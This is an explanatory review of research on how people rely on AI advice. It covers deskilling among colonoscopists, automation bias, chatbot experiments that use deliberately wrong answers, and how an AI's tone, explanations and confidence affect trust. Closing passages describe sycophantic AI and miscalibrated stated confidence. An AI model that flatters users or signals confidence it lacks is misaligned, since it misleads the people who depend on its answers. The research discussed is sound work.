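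Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop is six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years.

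The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

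When doctors used the AI system, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it before it was introduced. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise the rate, by about eight percentage points on average. The data fit two explanations. The patients or the pace of work may have changed, which would explain low rates both with AI and without it. Or the doctors may have become less attentive in general, which is the explanation Budzyń and colleagues prefer. They suggest that the control groups in earlier trials may have been affected in the same way.

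It is also unclear that the doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues try to rule out ordinary drift over time by arguing that the abilities of experienced doctors would hardly change within a few months. But that argument would make it just as unlikely that the doctors forgot how to spot an adenoma. It is more plausible that their habits changed, and that they searched the screen less actively because they had got used to waiting for a marker. In a letter under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) more favourably describe the change as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is off or wrong.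 In their published reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study "hypothesis-generating".

Most later evidence points in the opposite direction. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of such a system. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

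| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did detectably worse after giving up the AI than before using it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The two studies, which share an author (Yuichi Mori), measured slightly different things. The Polish figures include small adenomas, which the Norwegian figures exclude and which a less watchful doctor would presumably miss first. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

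A study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes this as reassuring but notes that the data come from one hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

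*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study as direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI. That study was an uncontrolled comparison, and two later studies found no decline, so the evidence that a few months with AI make experts worse is weak. None of this research tests Bainbridge's larger worry about people who never learn to do the work unaided. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they joined their study.

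### Bias or sensible economy

The user who stops checking after 238 clean outputs has followed the evidence and saved time, so it may seem unfair to accuse them of automation bias. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out that philosophers use the word "bias" in two senses. In the first, a bias is an assumption that narrows the possibilities when the evidence leaves too many open. Such biases are neutral, and nobody could think without them. In the second, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as a norm of rationality or morality. The user is clearly biased in the first sense, and the dispute is about whether they are also biased in the second.

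Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, people follow the system without looking at easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they look at the evidence and follow the system anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as a kind of negligence when the stakes are high, because the person ought to have taken more care, but not when checking would have been unreasonably burdensome. On their account, an operator with an impossible workload is not biased, and neither is someone who had no contrary evidence within reach.

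A person who stops checking can be negligent even if they have correctly calculated that stopping saves them time, because someone else may bear the loss. In the example, the same person does the check and bears the loss, but in much professional work these are different people. If a lawyer bears only a tenth of the loss from a missed error and the client bears the rest, the lawyer's share is 24 minutes, and a one-minute check stops being worth the lawyer's time after 22 clean outputs instead of 238.

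The strong form is more controversial. A sceptic will say that people usually override their own judgement because they are unsure of it and the system has a good record, which is rational deference, not bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do, so the user's confidence in their own judgement is irrelevant. They also give the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people with this kind of income, but defers to it because it has generally been accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the decision turns out to be wrong, we can fairly call it biased, however unsure the officer was.

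The example is convincing mainly because the officer ignored a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. The first reply proves less, because trust can be reasonable on the evidence even when it doesn't match the system's real abilities. The 9% of users who happen to see 238 correct outputs from a system that is wrong 1% of the time rely on it too much, and checking would save them time. But their overreliance comes from bad luck, and it would be odd to call that a bias.

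It is easier to find fault with what people do after they stop checking. Someone who counts unchecked outputs as successes, or ignores what they could learn from a check about future outputs, makes a mistake that always pushes them towards checking too little. That does look like a systematic departure from a norm. We can't tell from the usage data whether people really reason this way, because a programmer who stopped reading commands for good reasons leaves the same record as one who stopped for bad reasons.

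Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational, especially where it clearly outperforms people at something they can't verify, and that a single error need not lower a person's general trust. They find deference hard to defend when errors recur and the person doesn't adjust. But users can adjust only to errors they find out about, so occasional spot checks are worthwhile even when no single output seems to need one.

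## Experiments on following wrong AI advice and ignoring right advice

In recent experiments with chatbots, participants accepted most of the wrong answers they looked at. But in other studies, fact-checkers and radiologists gave too little weight to AI advice that was better than their own judgement.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

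Some participants had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each time with a short explanation. Participants could choose whether to consult it and could enter any answer. Shaw and Nave report 1,372 participants across three experiments, although the samples they list separately add up to 1,375.

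In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on just over half of the puzzles. They followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone. Their confidence did not reliably fall when the chatbot had given them more wrong answers.

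Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking. To measure the two, they pooled all the cases in which a participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted a case as surrender if the participant followed the wrong answer (73.2%) and as offloading if the participant rejected it and solved the puzzle (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, the participant rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

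This measure doesn't show why participants gave the chatbot's wrong answer. People often reach that answer by themselves, so a participant who had already settled on ten cents before seeing the chatbot's answer would count as having surrendered. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If participants who didn't consult the chatbot did as well as people working alone, those who consulted it when it was wrong must have solved about 19%. (The same assumption implies that people solved about 92% when they consulted it and it was right, which fits the 92.7% of right answers they followed.) So for every 100 wrong answers people looked at, they followed about 80, but they solved only about 27 fewer puzzles than they would have alone. In most of the other cases they would have been wrong anyway. The effect is still large, but it is about a third the size of the headline figure.

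In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, with 450, some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table covers only the puzzles on which participants consulted the chatbot.

| Experiment and condition | Wrong answers followed (over-reliance) | Right answers rejected (under-reliance) |
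|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or payment | 79.8% | 7.3% |
| 2: no time limit | 74.6% | 19.7% |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| 3: no payment or feedback | 80.0% | 12.4% |
| 3: payment and feedback | 57.7% | 7.8% |

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants with a time limit consulted the chatbot on 50% of the puzzles, compared with 54% for those without one, and followed its wrong answers about as often. Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to push people towards the chatbot. The limit mainly made people worse at the puzzles. Without the chatbot, they solved 33% with a time limit and 47% with no limit. The chatbot's accuracy affected scores about as much in both groups. Among people who used it at least twice, those with a time limit solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for those without a limit.

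### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer, but Shaw and Nave did not measure how often they did. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash got wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

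The five experiments had 3,132 participants. In the first, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. A second experiment replaced the live model with recordings of its wrong answers, and people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared next to every question without anyone asking for it, and unpaid participants declined 35% of the questions without the advice and 1% with it.

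Across the unpaid groups in the three later experiments, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

In these three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They received no feedback. The table below shows the results for 843 people who got a reminder of these terms before every question. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

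| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, unpaid | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, paid | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, paid | 8% | 16% | 76% |

In the unpaid groups, the share of right answers fell by 17 percentage points, so some people must have given up answers they knew or would have guessed correctly. The share would not have fallen if people had used the AI's answers only where they would otherwise have declined to answer. The scoring may exaggerate the drop a little. For a question about which vehicle a character drives, "a car" counted as right, but the model's more specific "Fiat 500" presumably counted as wrong when someone copied it.

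Capraro told IBM that this looked less like taking a second opinion than like "outsourcing the judgment altogether", because people usually move only part of the way towards a human adviser's view. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because his experiments had no human adviser. People also can move part of the way only when the answer is something like a number, not when they are choosing between hairstyles.

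### Was it reasonable to follow?

Participants' greater willingness to answer may have been sensible, given what they knew. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that, and the experimenters never told them which model gave the advice. When the experimenters put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the vehicle question but were often right about the others, so someone used to such chatbots had good reason to expect a right answer.

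Under the payment rule, answering pays on average if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A participant who thought the model was right 60% of the time should therefore have answered. Their belief about the model would have been wrong, but declining less often was a sensible response to it.

Applying most of these results to ordinary use is misleading because the AI in the experiments was wrong unusually often. Shaw and Nave's chatbot, for example, was wrong half the time, far more often than the systems most people have probably used for everyday questions. Suppose people kept the error rates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment while using a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. For every 100 answers they looked at, they would accept about four wrong ones and reject about seven right ones. At any accuracy above roughly 92%, they would reject right answers more often than they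 accepted wrong ones. The rates would probably change with the system's accuracy, but people who follow 80% of wrong answers could still be relying too little on a good system.

The defence is weaker when the advice is easy to check. Anyone can find the mistake in the ten-cent answer by adding two numbers, yet participants followed wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, so their reliance was poorly calibrated.

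Shaw and Nave's third experiment helps to explain why. Participants who received payment and feedback followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers (58% instead of 80%) and slightly more of its right ones (92% instead of 88%). They must have been judging individual answers, because feedback should have made them follow both less often if they had relied only on a belief that the chatbot was reliable and couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Many of the unpaid participants could presumably have caught more errors too, but did not try hard enough.

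That failure to try may have been reasonable, since an unpaid participant gains nothing by checking, as in the checking calculation for ordinary users. The experiment also can't show whether payment or feedback made the difference, because the same people got both. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback and found a modest effect. In their experiment with reminders, paid participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. This suggests that feedback contributed to the larger effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but the tasks differ too much to be sure, because people can solve a puzzle by thinking harder but can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen.

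Even with payment and feedback, people followed 58% of the wrong answers. Whether this was too many depends partly on how much weight they should have given their earlier experience with chatbots. Someone who treats that experience as equivalent to ten answers, nine of them right, should expect the chatbot to be right 75% of the time (12 in 16) after seeing six more answers, three of them wrong. That is still better than the 64% that paid participants solved without it. Someone who considers this chatbot unlike any they have used, and starts with no view of its accuracy, should expect 50% after the same six answers and trust their own reasoning instead.

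Participants could check the chatbot's answers, but enough of them failed to do so that, when it was wrong, the group given payment and feedback solved only 45.5% of the puzzles, about 19 percentage points fewer than without it. In the group without payment or feedback, the drop was about 12 points. The difference between these drops is too uncertain to show that payment and feedback made wrong advice more harmful, but there is no sign that they made it less harmful. People who were trying harder could solve more puzzles unaided, so wrong answers could lower their scores more.

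### The effort of correcting, and attitudes to AI

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied people who review AI output as a job, in an experiment with 2,784 participants. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that was correct "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They made the first three either all right or all wrong, and four of the remaining seven wrong. Only the last seven counted towards the results.

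Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one of the AI's. This extra work made them reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result in its discussion of automation bias. But these participants also made fewer needless changes, and they handled 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the others. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, there was no difference in accuracy. The extra work thus increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. If fewer of the AI's figures had been wrong, the requirement would have looked better, because there would have been more correct figures to leave unchanged.

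Participants' ability also mattered. They correctly handled 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but they caught only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by applying the definitions at the bottom of the screen. More care might not have helped them much with these errors. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, perhaps because they were already doing their best or thought they couldn't win it.

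In Beck's experiment, three wrong AI figures at the start also had no effect on how people treated the next seven. One early failure made people much more careful in the life-support simulation run by Manzey's group, but a warning light made that failure obvious. Nobody told Beck's participants about the errors, and those who missed them learned nothing about the AI.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, so the task can't have influenced their answers. Those with favourable attitudes missed more errors. Sceptics made more needless changes but were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues regard attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance. Shaw and Nave also found that people with more trust in AI followed more wrong answers, but they measured trust after the puzzles, so some participants may have reported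 more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

The sceptics' advantage depends on how often the AI was wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sceptics catch ten more of every 100 wrong figures than other people do, but also reject five more of every 100 right ones. They would judge nearly four percentage points more of the figures correctly if four in seven were wrong, but about four points fewer if only one in 20 were wrong.

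*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) also found that people with more positive attitudes to AI did worse when they had AI guidance. The 295 participants judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that supposedly came from AI or from people. The guidance was right only half the time, no better than chance. Among participants with human guidance, general trust in humans made no difference to how well they told the faces apart.

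Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be "uniquely placed" to bias people. Their comparison is too weak to show this, because attitudes to AI and trust in other people are different things and were measured with different questionnaires. A person may think well of people in general and still have no opinion about whether strangers can recognise a computer-generated face.

### Ignoring advice that is right

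In the interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Purdue University researcher Alex Moehring described two experiments in which people used AI too little. In one, he and his colleagues gave fact-checkers an AI system's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true. The fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when its estimate was 95%. On statements where the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone.

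In the other experiment, more than 225 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with an AI system that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. On average, the system didn't make their assessments more accurate.

Moehring and his colleagues compared these people with someone who combines evidence by Bayes' rule. When two pieces of evidence are independent, the rule is

final odds = initial odds × strength of own evidence × strength of the AI's evidence

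Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and a fact-checker's knowledge favours "false" by 2 to 1. The AI's score of 95% favours "true" by 19 to 1. The combined odds are 19 to 2 that the statement is true, a probability of about 90%.

A fact-checker could still reject the statement for either of two reasons. They might be overconfident in their own information, treating it as favouring "false" by 20 to 1, which lowers their estimate of the probability that the statement is true to 49%. Or they might judge their own information correctly but treat the AI's evidence as favouring "true" by only 3 to 2, which gives 43%. Moehring calls this second mistake "AI neglect". Both mistakes lead to the same decision, but overconfident people need to learn how accurate they are themselves, while those who neglect the AI need to learn how accurate it is.

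Overconfidence explained most of the fact-checkers' departures from Bayes' rule. The radiologists gave their own information about the right weight, and their under-response came almost entirely from AI neglect. Moehring's explanation is that radiologists spend years learning how reliable their own readings are but have had much less chance to learn how reliable an AI system is.

The radiologists generally gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but they gave them too much when the predictions rested on evidence they had already considered, because they counted that evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 70% chance of pneumonia, and an AI system also gives 70% based only on the same shadow. The estimate should stay at 70%, because the AI has added no new information. A radiologist who starts from even odds and treats the two estimates as independent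 would multiply the odds and arrive at about 84%. This double-counting may be why the AI's confident predictions, particularly that a patient did not have a condition, made radiologists more accurate, while its uncertain predictions made them less accurate than they were without it.

The best-known form of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described in 2015. According to Beck and colleagues' summary of the research, people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake become reluctant to use it, even if it outperforms humans overall. Later work found the opposite pattern, "algorithm appreciation", in which people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's in structured tasks.

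These findings are compatible with the experiments on wrong chatbot answers. Algorithm aversion starts when someone sees an error, and most participants in those experiments never learned that the advice was wrong. The exceptions were the people who got feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. They rejected fewer of the chatbot's right answers, whereas people who had become averse to it should have rejected more. But this figure includes only puzzles on which they still consulted the chatbot, so it leaves out anyone who stopped using it after seeing an error.

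People's confidence in their own judgement helps explain who follows AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study of pathologists' use of AI, cites older research by John Lee and Neville Moray which found that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. It also cites a finding that less experienced doctors changed their diagnoses more often when a computer disagreed. The people answering film questions without AI rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers to the model's, whereas a radiologist looking at an X-ray usually has an opinion already. Confidence protects people from wrong advice, but the fact-checkers' results show that it also leads them to reject good advice.

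### Expertise and the content of the advice

Many of the experiments in which people followed wrong advice used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares ten studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the ten used crowd workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three tested experts on tasks like their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four that found no bias all used experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies may come from participants having no reason to review the advice properly.

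This is a good reason not to apply crowd workers' error rates to professionals. But experts in a study may show no automation bias because they ignore the AI completely, even when it is right.

Professional experience doesn't always prevent over-reliance, either. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, published in PNAS Nexus in June 2026, Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos tested more than 1,300 Greek teachers. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, each teacher saw a piece of student work with a grade that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had.

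Teachers corrected overly lenient grades about as often whichever source they were told the grades came from, but they were significantly less likely to correct overly harsh grades if they thought the grades came from AI. The work and the grade were the same under both labels, so the label must have caused the difference. This is direct evidence that people use a cue in judging an output even when they have the means to check it in front of them. It does not show that teachers defer to AI in general, since the label had no such effect on lenient grades. Megalokonomou attributes the result to people taking strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence.

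The teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology. Being comfortable with AI is different from knowing the subject, and may make people less careful. In an experiment on national security decisions, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) found that people with more background in AI changed their answers more often after receiving advice, but the estimated increase faded at higher levels of background. If that pattern holds elsewhere, people who know a little about AI may be more easily swayed by its advice than beginners or specialists.

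The harsh grades also show that people respond to the content of advice as well as its source. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports a more troubling example from three experiments, each with 605 to 1,345 participants. People overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, the opposite of automation bias. But they were more willing to follow the advice when it matched ethnic stereotypes, a pattern the paper calls "selective adherence".

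Average error rates can conceal over-reliance that is concentrated on one group. Suppose a reviewer accepts every recommendation to investigate benefit claimants from one ethnic group for fraud, but carefully checks the rest. If that group makes up a tenth of the cases and the system is wrong equally often about everyone, the reviewer could accept only 10% of the wrong recommendations overall. That rate would be far lower than in any of Shaw and Nave's experiments, but everyone wrongly investigated would belong to that group.

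## How an AI system's manner affects whether it is believed

The Greek teachers treated the same harsh grade differently when it was labeled as coming from AI. How a system delivers an answer can also be a cue. The system may answer quickly or slowly, sound friendly or flat, give reasons, express uncertainty, or agree with what the user already thinks.

A person's manner is some evidence of what they know. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, review research showing that people reveal their confidence through their response times, movements and tone of voice as well as their words. People are typically more confident when they are more likely to be right, so a listener has reason to discount a hesitant answer.

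A language model weakens the connection between fluency and truth because it produces false sentences by the same process as true ones and can be equally fluent in both. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study in which several people considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

Since trust ratings don't measure reliance, the most useful experiments on these cues also count the right and wrong answers that people accept.

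### Speed

In Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment, 113 people watched two others choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The instructions described one as another participant and the other as a robot, but a program generated the choices and response times of both from the same earlier participant's results. After each choice, observers rated how confident the chooser had seemed, from 0 to 100.

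Observers gave higher ratings to faster choices, and speed affected their ratings of the robot about a quarter more than their ratings of the person. They also rated the robot as more confident overall (54 versus 46), although the robot and the person performed identically.

These ratings measure how confident the system seemed, not how much people trusted it. Observers who attributed more confidence to an agent tended to call it more trustworthy, but the correlation was only 0.23. Colombatto and Fleming didn't test whether people follow fast advice more often than slow advice, but they did test whether labelling advice as a person's or an algorithm's affects how often people follow it. In that experiment, 52 people made their own choice, saw the choice of "another participant" or "a computer algorithm", and could then change their minds. When the advice disagreed with them, their odds of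 switching were about four times as high if it was attributed to the algorithm. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives an overall switching rate of 29.5% on these trials, while its statistical model implies about 61% for the person's advice and 87% for the algorithm's.

People's beliefs about a system also affect how they interpret its manner. In another experiment, 57 people watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54% right. Both algorithms then got 65% right and responded equally fast, but people still rated the first as more confident (59 against 55). A system with a good reputation may therefore seem more confident than an unknown one giving the same answer.

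Speed may have been a useful cue in the first experiment, because the response times came from a real person who was probably slower when unsure. A chatbot's response time depends partly on the length of its answer and the load on its servers. Some models also work through a problem before answering, so a long wait might mean the question is hard or the model has done more checking.

### Conversational tone and warmth

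In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested the effect of conversational tone on 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent one question from a prepared list and received an answer containing false information. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People who got a highly conversational version of the assistant found its information more credible than people who got a less conversational version did. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational tone suppresses the usual belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement.

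The assistant was wrong every time, so its tone couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to believe it. The experiment also can't show whether a conversational tone makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that tone might make right answers more credible by the same amount.

Liao and Sundar also varied how much help people had in checking the answer. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them could ignore the button, while the rest had to click it before continuing. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the people who had a choice clicked, but they may have been more sceptical from the start. The compulsory button avoids this problem,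 though McVerry gives no separate result for it.

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three of the six. People could question the chatbot further, search the web or consult another AI system. For half of the participants, the chatbot was warm. It opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to talk more about the topic, but otherwise gave the same answers as it gave the other half.

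The warm chatbot roughly doubled people's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (odds ratio 2.1, 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.9). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But the estimate for right answers was almost the same (1.9, interval 1.0 to 3.8). Only the estimate for wrong answers reached statistical significance, and both were close to the usual threshold. The simplest interpretation is that warmth made people agree with the chatbot more in general. It did not detectably reduce their accuracy, either overall or on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. Someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of the other two wrong options, so extra agreement with the chatbot didn't always replace a right answer.

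These odds also come from a model that adjusts for people's confidence in their answers and how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. People gave those ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so its warmth may have influenced the ratings too, and the adjusted odds may not capture warmth's whole effect.

Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere, which depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary web page for every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look. If checking habits are this stable, a change of tone probably matters most for people who don't check.

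### Explanations

An explanation can help a user find a mistake, but the user may also take its presence as a sign of competence without examining it. Many systems generate an explanation after producing an output, by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to it. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that such an explanation can't be fully faithful to an opaque model, because a model with a complete and faithful explanation would no longer be opaque. They also point out that the 2016 programme that established the field, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, made users' trust its central objective. By that standard, an explanation that persuades people to trust a wrong answer would count as a success.

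In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made a first judgement, saw an AI system's recommendation and then made a final decision. Of these, 102 also saw how much various features of the car had pushed the recommendation up or down. The system was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that half its recommendations were wrong. Participants never learned how well they or the system had done.

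The paper gives correlations, not averages for each group, but these imply roughly the following differences:

| | Effect of showing explanations | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How transparent the system seemed, on a 7-point scale | +0.8 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Trust in its competence, on a 7-point scale | +0.3 | −0.1 to 0.8 |
| Right judgements abandoned for wrong advice, of 12 | +0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
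| Wrong judgements corrected by right advice, of 12 | +0.1 | −0.2 to 0.3 |

Explanations clearly made the system seem more transparent, but the other differences could be due to chance. The count of abandoned judgements also leaves out cases of over-reliance where the participant and the system made the same mistake from the start.

Matschak and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations can increase over-reliance. In their statistical model, explanations make a system seem more transparent, which has opposing effects on over-reliance. People who found the system more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning more correct judgements. But among people who trusted the system equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent abandoned fewer correct judgements.

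Explanations may work because people treat them as proof of competence, but the experiment gives only weak evidence for this. Only the explanations were randomly assigned, and the researchers asked about transparency, trust and responsibility after the task, when participants who had just followed the system's advice had a reason to call it competent.

The 2024 fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues summarise, gives better evidence about wrong answers. People who checked claims using ChatGPT's explanations were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages, and about equally accurate overall. But when ChatGPT was wrong, the people using its explanations did worse. ChatGPT explained both its right and wrong answers, so having an explanation did not show whether an answer was right.

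### Stated confidence

Whether a chatbot expresses doubt also affects how much people trust and rely on it. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people reported less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The first-person phrases reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it.

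Expressions of doubt help people most when they appear on the answers that are wrong. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 answers right and expresses doubt about 20, and a user checks only those 20. If the system expresses doubt at random, about four of the 20 will be wrong, and the user will miss the other 16 errors. If 12 of the 20 are wrong, the same amount of checking catches 12 errors. A system that adds the same caveat to every answer doesn't help the user decide which ones to check.

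The available measurements suggest that models' stated confidence has been a poor guide to their accuracy. ActuIA's *GPT more confident on difficult tasks where it makes the most mistakes* describes a preregistered study of GPT-4o, ChatGPT and o3, whose main finding is a "hard-easy effect". People show this effect too, tending to be overconfident about hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, about easy ones.

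The headline overstates this finding, because a hard-easy effect only requires confidence to fall more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, not to rise. For example, a model might be 90% accurate with 85% stated confidence on easy questions, and 40% accurate with 70% stated confidence on hard ones. A user who took the 70% literally would rely on the model far too much, but one who noticed that it was lower than usual would still know which answers to check first.

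Xu, Wen and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that the stated confidence of Llama 3, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o varied less with question difficulty than people's confidence does. When the researchers told a model to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, its stated confidence also shifted in line with stereotypes. A user who asks a chatbot to "answer as an experienced lawyer" may therefore get a more confident answer that draws on no additional legal knowledge.

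### Agreement with the user

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic when it agrees with users without good reason. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that they have measured this in very different ways. Some studies count agreement with false claims, while others count endorsement of the user's conduct in a quarrel or support for their political views. People who prefer a flattering assistant to one that argues with them may simply dislike arguments, so the paper also uses a neutral assistant that presents several perspectives.

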